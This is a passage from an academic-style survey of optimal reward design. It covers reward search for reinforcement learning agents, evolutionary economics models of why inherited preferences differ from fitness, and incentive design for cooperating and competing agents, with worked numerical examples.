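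Training new agents on the final reward helps to detect a candidate that scored highest by luck. Ma and colleagues did this five times for each final reward, and *MLREF* does the same. But if the new agents use the same algorithm and environment, their results don't show whether the reward will work with a different algorithm or in a different environment.

A designer who needs a more general reward can test every candidate with several learners and average the scores. This fits the optimal reward problem if the program draws the learner at random, as it can draw the environment. With three learners, Eureka's 400 training runs per task would become 1,200. For each learner, the winning reward could at best match the reward that is optimal for that learner alone, but it would be less likely to fail when the designer changes algorithms.

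The same applies to environments. Niekum's search favoured rewards that worked with food and water in different positions. Averaging protects against the variation the designer includes, but not against a shortcut missing from every test environment, like the one that defeated Metoyer's bonuses.

### Search or gradient?

Hungry-Thirsty allows a rough comparison between gradient ascent and evolutionary search. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, started with a random reward and improved it by passing the gradient of fitness back through the agent's learning. This took more than 100 iterations, each based on one lifetime, but only minutes of computing time, whereas they say exhaustive or genetic search takes hours. Their reward did almost as well as the best one from the exhaustive search, while Niekum's evolved rewards did better than that best one. The experiments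 were separate, so the difference in quality may not be due to the search method.

The gradient method is faster because a single lifetime can show how to change every number in the reward. But Dabney and Barto had to know the equation for fitness and be able to differentiate it with respect to the reward. Their method also got no gradient from a lifetime in which the agent never ate, so they then had to search by trial and error, changing the reward at random and trying again.

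Search by trial works with any agent program that accepts a reward, even one whose inner workings the designer can't see, and with any objective the designer can compute from the agent's behaviour. This flexibility is most useful when each training run takes little compute or many computers are available. If the learner is differentiable and the designer only needs to adjust a few weights, following the gradient will usually take far fewer lifetimes.

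The rewards also differ in how easily people can read them. A reward network learned by gradient ascent may contain thousands of weights with no obvious meaning. Eureka's rewards have named terms, so a designer can notice that one term rewards a robot hand for keeping its fingers away from an object. Gradient methods can also produce readable rewards if they adjust only the weights of a few terms that a person has named. Even with a readable reward, the designer can't tell from reading it what an agent will learn, and still has to watch the trained agent.

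Language models also make it easier to do without a reward. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a model writes the code that controls a robot, watches one attempt and revises the code. This takes much less computation than training an agent for every candidate reward, though according to the paper, peak performance will probably be lower on tasks that benefit from extensive reinforcement learning. The method is a practical version of the alternative Sorg considered, in which the designer searches directly for the agent's behaviour.

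## Why natural selection gives organisms preferences that differ from fitness

Economists were studying why people's preferences differ from fitness before Singh and colleagues posed the optimal reward problem with natural selection as the designer. Economists describe people's choices with a utility function, which people act as if they were maximising. Utility corresponds to the agent's reward, and fitness corresponds to the designer's objective. People want sugar, status and safety from snakes for their own sake, not just as a means to having descendants, and many use contraception. This is puzzling because selection favours whoever leaves the most surviving descendants.

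Economic theorists usually start from axioms about choice and don't ask where preferences come from, an approach that Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call "creationist". Robson and Robalino belong to a small group of economists who ask which utility functions selection would favour. The group often writes as if Nature were an employer designing a contract for a worker, but this is shorthand for a process without a planner. Children inherit utility functions with small random variations, and the functions that lead to more descendants become more common. The economist works out which function eventually predominates.

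### Ancestral experience and local knowledge

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from what information is available to natural selection and to individuals. Selection responds to regularities that last for many generations. If people who like carrots a little more have more surviving children, the taste spreads even if nobody knows about vitamin A.

An individual can respond to facts that are too local and short-lived for selection to adapt behaviour to, such as where the game is this week or whether a rival is guarding the food. Inherited behaviour that ignored these facts would often be wrong, so selection favours leaving the choice to the individual.

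But individuals interpret what they see imperfectly, because they are not born with an accurate picture of how the world works. To value sex only for the descendants it produces, for example, a person would need to know that a random encounter leads to a birth about 2 per cent of the time, and how that chance varies with age and health. Mutation can strengthen a desire far more easily than it can build such knowledge into a brain. One lifetime is also too short to learn which nutrients lead to healthy births, or how likely a famine is after many good years.

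Samuelson and Swinkels prove that a person who perfectly understood how choices affect survival and reproduction would do best with a desire for descendants alone. That person would already count everything a meal contributes to both. With an extra liking for food, the person would count part of that value twice and eat too much. A separate desire can improve choices only when the person misjudges their consequences.

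### An illustration: handling a snake

Suppose that 8 per cent of the snakes a person judges harmless are venomous, but the person believes the figure is 1 per cent. Handling a harmless snake adds 2 units of fitness, perhaps because it is edible, and a bite from a venomous one subtracts 100. The true expected value of handling such a snake is 0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 100 = −6.16. The person estimates it as 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98, and so picks up the snake.

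Now suppose the person inherits a fear that makes handling a snake feel as bad as losing 7 units of fitness.

| | Gain of 2 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of handling the snake | −6.16 | 10.4 |
| Value the person believes it has | 0.98 | 18.8 |
| Believed value minus the fear | −6.02 | 11.8 |

The fear stops the person from handling the snake for a small gain, but still lets a hungry person handle it when the gain is 20. An inherited rule never to touch snakes would forgo the larger gain. The fear can have this effect without changing the person's belief that only 1 per cent of these snakes are venomous.

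If the person believed the correct figure of 8 per cent, the best fear would be zero. Handling is worthwhile when the gain exceeds about 8.7, and without fear the person would choose it in exactly those cases. With a fear of 7, they would refuse any gain below about 16.3 and miss many good opportunities.

### The choices that a desire can change

The best fear for the mistaken person is about 7.6. When the gain is 8.7, handling the snake is neither good nor bad overall, but the person values it at about 7.6, so a fear of that size makes them indifferent exactly when they should be. With a fear of 7, the person still wrongly picks up the snake for gains between about 8.1 and 8.7.

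Samuelson and Swinkels prove a general version of this. In their model, a person accepts or rejects an option, such as eating some food. Accepting leads to success, which might mean surviving to reproduce, with probability p, and rejecting leads to success with probability q. The person wants success, which has a utility of 1, and may also get a utility y from the act of accepting. If δ is the person's estimate of p − q, the person accepts when δ + y is positive. The best y satisfies

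E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

In words, the person should be indifferent when the evidence, correctly interpreted, favours neither choice.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the person perceives it correctly. The probability q is always 1/3, but the person perceives it as a random number between 0 and 1. The model's crucial restriction is that the person trusts both impressions equally. Without a taste for the option, the person accepts whenever p seems higher than q, and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best taste is worth 1/3 and raises this to about 52.5 per cent, while someone who knew that q was 1/3 would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time. The taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost by misinterpreting q.

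A better way of turning impressions into probabilities wouldn't help without such a taste. If the person applies the same increasing rule to both impressions, the higher impression still gets the higher probability, so the choices stay the same.

A desire matters only when a decision is close, so the best desire can favour an option that the person usually overrates. Suppose the option's true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ when the person's estimate is δ. If δ is usually around 0.6, the true advantage is usually around 0.4, so the person usually overrates the option. But when δ is −0.2, the true advantage averages zero, so the person underrates the option when the decision is close. The best y, the extra push that the desire adds to the estimate, is therefore 0.2.

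The less informative a person's estimate is, the less weight it should have against an inherited desire. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking. People can hold off for a few seconds before the urge becomes overwhelming, and they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should stop blinking.

### Dangers that teach and dangers that kill

Natural selection need not give people a fear that they can safely learn for themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms, although both can be deadly. In their example, a swamp with venomous snakes kills one visitor in 1,000, and the rest notice nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 but makes the others very sick, so survivors can learn to avoid it.

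Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe usually gets sick once and stops eating it, so their total risk of death is about 0.2 per cent. The swamp gives no such warning, so someone who wrongly thinks it is safe keeps crossing it, and over 1,000 crossings their risk of death reaches about 63 per cent. Selection should therefore favour a strong fear of the swamp that persists even when people think it is safe.

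### Sound reasoning with missing information

Even people who reason well can benefit from preferences that differ from fitness. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider people who draw the right conclusions from what they observe but lack the evidence their ancestors' lives provided. In one example, people can't directly observe whether a partner's immune system is compatible with their own, which affects their children's health. But compatible partners seem to smell better to them, so they can choose well without knowing why.

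In their simplest model, a person chooses an amount x, and fitness falls with the square of its distance from an unknown ideal. Suppose x is how much fat to eat. Ancestral experience suggests 10 units, and the person's own observations suggest 4. If the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, the best estimate is (3 × 10 + 4)/4 = 8.5. A person who wanted only fitness would eat 4 units, because the ancestral evidence isn't available to them. The same person would eat 8.5 with the utility function

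utility = fitness − 3(x − 10)²

In general, the weight on the second term is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of total precision that comes from the ancestral evidence. If that evidence is uninformative, λ is zero and the best utility function is fitness.

In this model, the added desire makes up for all the missing information, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels' example it recovered less than half of the loss. But Rayo and Robson assume that selection can fit the utility function perfectly. They acknowledge that inborn knowledge of the facts, or a utility function that rewards the right action in every situation, would lead to the same choices, but they reject both as unrealistic for humans. The model therefore shows that separate desires are a good solution, but not that they are the only one.

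Rayo and Robson extend the model to people who learn from each other. Suppose one person can see what another chooses, but not the observations behind the choice. If ancestral evidence is as precise as each person's own, the observer should give the other's choice a weight of two thirds and their own observations one third. If ancestral evidence is eight times as precise, the other's choice should get nine tenths. Rayo and Robson use this result to explain experiments by Cook and Mineka in 1989. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they quickly learn it by seeing another monkey's fear. They are much harder to teach to fear flowers this way. Monkeys therefore seem to inherit a readiness to learn the fear of snakes, rather than the fixed fear in the invented example.

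### Temptation

People often find a steak harder to resist when it is in front of them than when it is in the freezer. Samuelson and Swinkels explain this as another way that natural selection matches the strength of a desire to the quality of a person's information. A hunter may have good reasons to think that today's hunt is too dangerous. But a person who turns down a ready-to-eat steak because food seems plentiful is more likely to be making a mistake, since a famine could come next year.

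A single liking for steak can't suit both the decision to hunt and the decision to eat steak that is already there. If the liking is strong, people hunt when they shouldn't, and if it is weak, they leave food uneaten. In one numerical example, the best added utility for accepting is 1/8 when the choice is whether to hunt and 3/8 when the steak is visible. A utility of 1/8 for eating and −1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten produces both values, because the penalty applies only when the steak is there, which makes the difference between eating and not eating 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8.

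The penalty makes temptation unpleasant even for people who resist it. Someone on a diet may avoid a steakhouse even when certain to order a salad, because sitting next to an uneaten steak makes the salad less enjoyable. The penalty explains why people avoid temptations they know they will resist, unlike the bias towards the present that economists often use to explain such behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels's evidence for this account is mostly everyday experience, such as moving a bowl of cashews out of reach before dinner.

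### Why inherit a utility function at all?

Selection could instead have produced fixed responses, as it has in many simple organisms. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) examines why it would produce utility functions, using a bandit problem in which an individual repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. He shows that a utility function based on the expected rate of producing offspring lets individuals adapt quickly to any set of probabilities, using only a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about the probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for every set of probabilities must lead to the same choices as maximising this utility function.

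The second result depends on considering every possible environment, because a species that met only a few kinds could do just as well with a fixed response to each. A utility function is most useful when individuals face situations too new or too brief for selection to have shaped a response.

According to Robson and Robalino, individuals don't just count their offspring and repeat whatever produced the most, because one lifetime produces too few offspring for this to work reliably. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual who tries each option once, picks the better result and breaks ties at random will settle on A only two-thirds of the time.

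Individuals born with a preference for A have 5/3 offspring on average, and the experimenters have 14/9 once they have made their choice. The difference is about 7 per cent. If both groups started at the same size, the first would be about four times as large as the second after 20 generations. The inherited preference is better because it reflects the results of many ancestors' lives, whereas each experimenter has two observations.

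### Feelings with limited precision

A second group of models explains why people judge their lives by comparison with what they had last year or what their neighbours have, which the earlier arguments do not. These models treat utility as a physical signal in the brain with limited range and precision. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz gave two monkeys choices between gambles for juice and worked out a utility curve for each animal. When the monkeys unexpectedly received juice, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons closely followed these curves. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea that utility is something the brain produces as well as a summary of choices.

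Robson and Robalino then consider an individual who can sort outcomes only into a few levels. When two options fall into the same level, the individual picks one at random and is wrong half the time. Mistakes are rarest when the boundaries between levels divide the outcomes the individual usually meets into equally likely groups. With nine boundaries, each of the ten levels then contains a tenth of the outcomes, and the individual chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time. With very many boundaries, utility becomes an outcome's rank among those the individual usually meets. An outcome better than 80 per cent of them has a utility of 0.8, whether it is a good day's foraging or a large salary.

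This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes reduce fitness far more than others. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, shows that utility should rise most steeply where individuals choose often and where mistakes greatly reduce fitness. He uses this to explain why people's short-run and long-run interests conflict, and why their attitudes to risk depend on their circumstances.

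Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that happiness can range only from 0 to 1 and that people can't tell two actions apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. Suppose a forager's best strategy yields 100 pieces of fruit on average, the next best yields 99, and luck typically moves the result by about 10 either way. If happiness rises evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 200 pieces, the two strategies differ in expected happiness by only 0.005. If happiness is instead 1 for any result above 99.5 and 0 otherwise, they differ by about 0.04, so a forager who can detect differences as small as 0.01 will choose the better strategy.

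Rayo and Becker prove that a single step of this kind is the best possible happiness function in their model. As people's sensitivity improves, the step moves to the average result of the best action. Real feelings are less extreme than a step implies, and the model gives a smooth S-shaped curve when very high and very low levels of happiness strain the body.

### Habits and neighbours

A step in the wrong place doesn't help the forager choose between strategies. If the forest becomes richer and the two strategies yield 200 and 199 pieces, both almost always exceed 99.5, so the forager is equally happy with either. The step has to move as conditions change to remain useful.

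Rayo and Becker show that the benchmark against which people judge their results should move to the best available prediction of what a person who chooses well will achieve. If conditions drift randomly from year to year, the best prediction is last year's result, so people get used to whatever they have. If a shock such as the weather affects everyone, the best prediction is the average result of the person's peers, so people compare themselves with others.

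When both kinds of change occur, the standard is last year's own result plus the change in the peers' average. Suppose a hunter caught 50 animals last year while others averaged 60, and in this year's drought the others average 40. The hunter's standard is 50 + (40 − 60) = 30. A catch of 35 is therefore satisfying, although it is below both last year's catch and the others' current average. The formula also implies that people get used to their neighbours' success, so a neighbour who has always been richer affects them less than one who has just become richer.

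In this model, if everyone chooses well, only luck affects happiness. When good and bad luck are equally likely, people are happy half the time at any level of wealth. This would explain why happiness tends to return to its usual level, but it also means that happiness guides people's choices without measuring how well off they are.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, tested similar ideas on simulated reinforcement learning agents. They added terms to the task reward that depended on the agent's expectations and on how its results compared with a standard. Agents with these terms were less happy, by the paper's definition, but learned faster and did better at the task in a wide range of environments, because dissatisfaction led them to explore. The agents did worse when comparisons were too strong or when many options were similar.

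### The utility that decides and the utility that follows

In some versions of Rayo and Becker's model, people who foresee that their standard will shift have an incentive to do badly now, because this lowers the standard they will have to meet and makes them happier later. They don't have this incentive if they don't expect to get used to things, or if their standard depends on what they could have achieved.

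*The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) focuses on this problem. Decision utility is what people expect when they choose, and experienced utility is what they feel afterwards. In the paper's model, a person makes two choices in succession, and the first affects the possible outcomes of the second. As in Rayo and Becker's model, utility has a limited range, and the person can make small mistakes when two options feel almost equally good.

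Suppose a person can settle in a poor valley, where later choices lead to fitness between 95 and 105, or in a rich one, where they lead to fitness between 105 and 115. To help the person make those later choices well, experienced utility should run from 0 to 1 over the fitness range of the chosen valley. It then averages about 0.5 in either valley, so a person who foresaw this would see no reason to prefer the rich one. To guide the choice of valley, decision utility should instead run from 0 to 1 over the whole range from 95 to 115, which gives the poor valley an average of about 0.25 and the rich one about 0.75.

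Robson and Samuelson prove that the two utilities generally differ when selection has shaped both, even if the mistakes are very small. They apply this to a 1998 study by Schkade and Kahneman, who found that people expect to be much happier in California, although Californians are no happier than others. Schkade and Kahneman treat this expectation as an error that can lead to bad decisions. In Robson and Samuelson's model, the expectation is false but leads to the right choice for fitness. That choice may still be bad for the person, who may care more about being happy than about leaving descendants.

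Robson and Robalino's later model of shifting standards assumes that people correctly foresee how their feelings will adapt, whereas Robson and Samuelson's assumes they don't. Robson and Robalino use their model to explain why people like rising incomes. After each new income, the nearest boundary between levels of utility on either side of it moves one step towards it, and the other boundaries stay where they are. Suppose there is a single boundary, which therefore moves up after an income above it and down after an income below it. If incomes rise by a tenth of a step per period, the boundary keeps up by settling where income exceeds it 55 per cent of the time, so people are satisfied more often than they would be with a steady income. But people will choose a rising income for this reason only if they foresee how their feelings will adapt. Psychological evidence is needed to determine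 which assumption is right, and for which decisions.

### Can the models be wrong?

Critics often complain that researchers can invent an evolutionary explanation for any behaviour after seeing it. The information models are vulnerable to this criticism because they depend on what our ancestors believed and how wrong those beliefs were, which nobody can measure. Samuelson and Swinkels generally expect better information to go with weaker inherited desires, but they construct an example in which it goes with a stronger one. A strong desire could therefore reflect a large benefit in the past, poor information or an unusual pattern of errors. The facts that the models explain about snakes, temptation and life in California were also all known before the models were developed.

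Vromen (2003) argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's evolutionary scenarios overlook ideas and distinctions from other work on evolution, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

Selection should make people dislike risks they share with others more than equal risks they face separately. Robson and Robalino point out that other theories had not suggested this prediction. Suppose each member of an asexual population has either one or three offspring, with equal chances. If members' luck is independent, a large population roughly doubles every generation and grows about 1,000-fold in ten. If they all have good or bad luck together, five good and five bad generations multiply the population by 3⁵, or only 243. In laboratory experiments, Oprea and Robalino (2024) found a significant difference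 of this kind in how much people disliked the two types of risk.

This is better evidence for the evolutionary approach than an explanation of a known fact would be, but it supports a model of population growth, not the arguments about information or limited sensitivity. It also shows that the average number of offspring is not always the right measure of fitness, since the average is two in both cases.

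### Desires in a changed world

Inherited desires fit past environments, so they can do harm when conditions change, as Metoyer's bonuses did when a shortcut appeared. In the snake illustration, suppose that only 0.1 per cent of the snakes the person judges harmless are now venomous. Handling one for a gain of 2 is worth about 1.9, but a person with the old fear and belief still refuses.

The taste for sugar and fat is the usual example of such a mismatch. Samuelson and Swinkels agree that a desire to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter no longer makes sense for people who can expect to eat in spring, but they argue that mismatch only partly explains inner conflict. In their model, people would have struggled with temptation in the ancestral environment too, because desires that sometimes override a person's judgement were useful there.

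Contraception is a more serious challenge to any theory that expects modern behaviour to maximise fitness. When incomes rose in industrialising countries, birth rates fell, although richer parents could have raised more children. Rayo and Robson take this as evidence that offspring aren't all that people want. They accept that the mechanism in their model may no longer maximise fitness now that people can have sex without having children. The fall in birth rates fits their account, but it would fit any account in which people want things other than children, so it doesn't show that missing information is why people want those things.

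### Genes, relatives and rivals

All of these models treat the individual's reproductive success as the objective, but selection acts on genes, and a gene can also spread by making an individual help relatives that carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton proposed that selection favors helping a relative when the number of extra offspring the relative gains, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the number the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors giving up one child if that lets a sibling raise more than two extra children.

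Economists can accommodate this by adding relatives' offspring, appropriately weighted, to the objective. Rayo and Becker already count the well-being of kin among the goals that selection favoured. The information argument still applies, because people can't be sure who their relatives are or how much their help will achieve. A direct affection for the people one grew up with may work better than trying to calculate relatedness.

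This solution fails when some genes can spread at the expense of others in the same body. Some genes spread by getting into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm, even if they harm the animal. No single objective then describes what selection favours, so the comparison with a designer no longer holds.

Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that the best utility function for one person doesn't depend on which utility functions other people have. That is reasonable for preferences about eating or about avoiding snakes, but less so for a readiness to take revenge, which can benefit a person by deterring others who know about it.

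## Rewards for agents that act among other agents

A readiness to take revenge deters others because they react to what the avenger wants. It would therefore be valuable even to an avenger with perfect reasoning and complete information.

Team members share an objective, so they do not need to deter each other. A reward that differs from this objective can still help them because they are bounded.

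### A team with one objective

The designer of a team usually gives every member the team's objective as its reward. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, instead let the designer choose a separate reward for each of the n agents:

(R¹*, …, Rⁿ*) = argmax E[ U_O(h) ], where h ~ M⟨G¹(R¹), …, Gⁿ(Rⁿ)⟩

The score U_O still measures the performance of the whole team. The guarantee for a single agent also holds for the team if each agent's search set includes the team's objective.

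The experiments used pairs of agents that could not communicate. Each agent planned with UCT and knew how the world worked, but predicted its partner's moves from a record of past ones. In a world called Food-Shelter, food appears at the top of one of five corridors, and the shelter is at the bottom of the grid. The shelter breaks with probability 0.3 on each step and stays broken until an agent repairs it. The team gains 1 for each item of food and loses 1 for each step with a broken shelter. A trip to the food and back takes at least twelve steps. If both agents go, the shelter is broken for nearly ten of those steps on average, so one agent should stay behind.

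Each agent's reward was the team's objective plus a weight times the recency feature, which is high in places the agent has not visited lately. The agents started with a weight of zero and adjusted it with PGRD, the gradient method for planners. One agent typically learned a slightly positive weight, which kept it moving between corridors in search of food. The other learned a slightly negative weight, which kept it at the shelter. *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (Liu, Singh and colleagues), a shorter account of the experiments, adds that teams scored lower when their members did not learn different weights in this way.

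The researchers varied the planning depth and the number of sampled futures, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 5,000 steps. For any computing time per decision, teams with individually learned rewards scored highest. Teams whose two members shared one learned reward scored slightly lower, and teams that used the objective as their reward scored far lower. The time per decision included the time spent adjusting the reward, so the improvement from learned rewards is strong mitigation in Bratman and colleagues' sense.

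The difference was easier to see when agents were given an action for staying in place, which helps at the shelter but not in collecting food. In one setting, the food collector stayed in place 1,113 times per run when its reward was the team's objective, but 185 times with a learned reward.

At the greatest planning depth, the agents with the team's objective divided the work at least as well. Liu and colleagues explain that planning no longer limited the agents at that depth. The agents were still uncertain about each other, and learned rewards improved the score with all seven models the researchers tried for predicting a partner.

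A shared reward can work better than separate ones. In the second world, two agents had to trap a prey in a corner, a task without separate roles. They learned similar weights, and the teams with one shared learned reward scored highest, probably because one weight is easier to learn than two. The researchers built Food-Shelter to need two roles, so its results show how well individual rewards can work in a favourable case.

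In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer also looked for private rewards that would lead many learners to a good joint result. Liu and colleagues say that this line of work ignores the agents' particular limits, whereas their own rewards depend on those limits.

### A manager with a bonus for sales

Business rivals have different objectives, and each may gain by influencing what the other does. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied firms whose owners want profit but leave daily decisions to managers. An owner pays the manager in proportion to

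α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

The owner corresponds to the designer, profit to the objective, and this formula to the agent's reward. The managers are perfect maximisers who know all the relevant facts, including each other's contracts.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 30 per unit, and the price is 90 minus their total output. If both managers are paid for profit alone, each does best by subtracting the other's output from 60 and making half that many units. Both therefore make 20 units, the price is 50, and each firm earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

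Now the first owner gives profit and revenue equal weight in the manager's pay. Revenue then counts in full but costs count only half, so the manager acts as if a unit cost 15. The manager's best output rises to half the difference between 75 and the rival's output. The rival's manager sees the contract, expects the first firm to produce more, and cuts back. The first firm ends up producing 30 units and the rival 15.

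| Weight on sales | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either firm | 20 and 20 | 50 | 400 and 400 |
| 0.5 in the first firm only | 30 and 15 | 45 | 450 and 225 |
| 0.4 in both firms | 24 and 24 | 42 | 288 and 288 |

The first owner earns 50 more by paying the manager to pursue something other than profit. This contract changes what the manager wants, so the rival believes the manager will make 30 units. The rival would not believe an announcement of 30 from an owner who paid the manager for profit, because that manager would want to make only 22.5 units if the rival made 15.

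The second owner can do the same. When both choose their contracts, each puts a weight of 0.4 on sales, and both earn less than if neither had done so. Neither gains by going back alone, because an owner who returned to paying for profit while the rival kept its contract would earn 256 instead of 288.

In Sorg's definition of the optimal reward problem, the environment stays the same whichever reward the designer picks, so the reward affects the score only through the agent's actions. Here the rival is part of the environment and reacts to the contract itself. The argument that a perfect maximiser does best with the designer's own objective therefore fails, and making the agent more capable does not necessarily bring the best reward closer to that objective. The best reward is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the objective for one owner if the other's contract stays fixed, but when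 both owners choose, both can end up worse off.

### Conditions for the advantage

The sales bonus works only if the rival knows about it. If the first owner adopts equal weights in secret, the rival still makes 20 units. The first manager makes 27.5, the price falls to 42.5, and the firm earns about 344, less than the 400 it would earn with an ordinary profit contract.

Fershtman and Judd think it reasonable to assume that managers know each other's contracts, because contracts last a long time and rivals can learn about them from repeated dealings. Owners also want their contracts known. But an owner who has convinced the rival to make only 15 units could earn about 506 by secretly rewarding the manager for profit again. A careful rival would therefore want evidence that the published contract is the real one. A designer who published a program's reward function to gain an advantage would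 face the same doubt.

Owners also need a reason to give managers discretion. If owners knew demand exactly, each could order a manager to make 20 units, and no contract at the other firm could change that. Fershtman and Judd accept that their result is less convincing in that case. They assume that demand or costs become known only after the owners have written the contracts, so owners want managers who can respond to what they learn.

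The direction of the distortion depends on how the firms compete. Suppose the two products are similar but not identical, the managers set prices, and each firm sells 40 units minus twice its own price plus the rival's price. Each unit costs 10 to make. If managers are paid for profit alone, both firms charge 20 and each earns 200. But each owner wants a manager who will charge more, because the rival will respond by raising its price too, so each penalises sales revenue, with weights of about 1.14 on profit and −0.14 on revenue. Prices rise to about 20.9, so customers pay more and each firm earns about 208. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) shows the same contrast, with firms behaving more competitively when they choose quantities and more like a cartel when they choose prices.

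The distortion also shrinks as the number of firms grows. With the costs and demand from the quantity example, the weight on sales falls from 0.4 with two firms to about 0.18 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it bases its manager's pay on profit alone.

The evidence from real firms is weak. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) estimated how executives' pay depends on profit and sales, and the results did not confirm the model's predictions. Firms may also reward sales for reasons unrelated to rivals, so a sales bonus alone is little evidence for the theory.

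### When the reward costs money

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners can distort a manager's incentives at no extra cost, because they adjust the fixed part of the salary until the manager expects to earn just enough to take the job. A programmer can likewise double the number that a program receives as reward without spending any money.

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, consider a principal with a limited budget for adding bonuses to an agent's existing reward. An example is a navigation app that offers coupons to drivers who take less-used roads. In one illustration, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. The principal's favourite is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal, so the agent would need a bonus of 2 to be willing to choose it. With a budget of 1, the principal's best option is a third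 path, worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal.

The principal can therefore know exactly which behaviour would be best and still lack the budget to induce it. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that allocating the budget optimally is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but they give fast approximations for two broad classes of problem.

### Inherited preferences that others can see

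Natural selection can favour anger for a similar reason, even though no contract specifies it. In 1992, Güth and Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach, which studies how inherited preferences evolve when the results of people's choices also depend on what others do. Selection favours the preferences that bring better material results, regardless of how satisfied people are with those results.

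Suppose a thief gains 3 by robbing someone, who loses 3. If the victim takes revenge, the victim loses another 1 and the thief loses 5. A victim who cared only about material results would not take revenge, because the loss has already happened, so thieves can rob that person safely. An avenger would retaliate, leaving the thief with a net loss of 2. Thieves who can recognise avengers leave them alone, so the avengers lose nothing. If thieves can't recognise avengers and avengers are rare, avengers get robbed like everyone else and lose 4 instead of 3.

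In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) found that people with an incentive to retaliate can reproduce more successfully, even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the harm. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) gives general conditions that determine which preferences survive in a wide class of interactions, and applies them to overconfidence. The two-firm example suggests why overconfidence might help. A manager who wrongly believed that a unit cost 15 instead of 30 would make the same choices as one who weighted profit and sales equally, and would gain the same advantage if the rival knew of the mistake.

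Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied how stable outcomes depend on whether people can see each other's preferences. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that neither side could do better materially by changing only its own choice. In the two-firm example, each firm makes 20 units in this equilibrium.

When people can see each other's preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must be efficient. The two owners still end up with 288 each because they could choose only a fixed mixture of profit and sales, whereas Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences. Suppose everyone in a population makes 24 units and earns 288. A newcomer might make 24 against ordinary opponents but 15 against another newcomer. Two newcomers would then share the monopoly profit and earn 450 each, while doing no worse than anyone else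 in their other encounters. Their preferences would spread, so the outcome of 288 each could not last.

Most of these conclusions hold if people can almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. The exception is that some inefficient outcomes are stable when preferences are completely hidden, but not when people have even a tiny chance of seeing them. Newcomers who cooperate only when they recognise each other risk nothing the rest of the time, so even rare recognition gives them an advantage.

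Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that this exception depends on how much a glimpse reveals. Dekel and colleagues assume that a glimpse, however rare, fully reveals the other person's preferences. If people instead get a signal with almost no information, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which anyone who changed only their own choice would be worse off) is stable, however often they get the signal. Seeing someone's preferences clearly on rare occasions can therefore matter more than often receiving vague signals about them.

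### Evolving a reward for helping others

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether evolution could find rewards that make learning agents cooperate. Groups of five agents played two games in which they received a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean polluted water, which brings them no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and not at all when an area has been stripped. In both games, each agent has an incentive to keep collecting apples while the others clean or hold back.

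An agent's reward was its own score plus the output of a small neural network. In the more successful version, the network's inputs were the recent scores of all five players, with each point counting 2.5 per cent less at every step. The agents learned from this reward during play, while evolution slowly changed the network's weights. Agents without such a network ended up with a total score of about 0 per episode in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest.

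When the program matched players at random, evolving a separate reward network for each agent, selected by that agent's own score, did no better than the baseline in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Scores rose greatly when the program grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators met other cooperators. Grouping did not help without the reward networks.

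Random matching also worked if all five players in an episode had the same network and evolution selected networks by the group's total score. These agents did about as well as the grouped ones and as agents whose reward earlier researchers had designed by hand to make them dislike inequality. In Cleanup, the evolved network mostly rewarded agents for other players' gains. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated reward, perhaps because agents also had to stop each other from taking too much.

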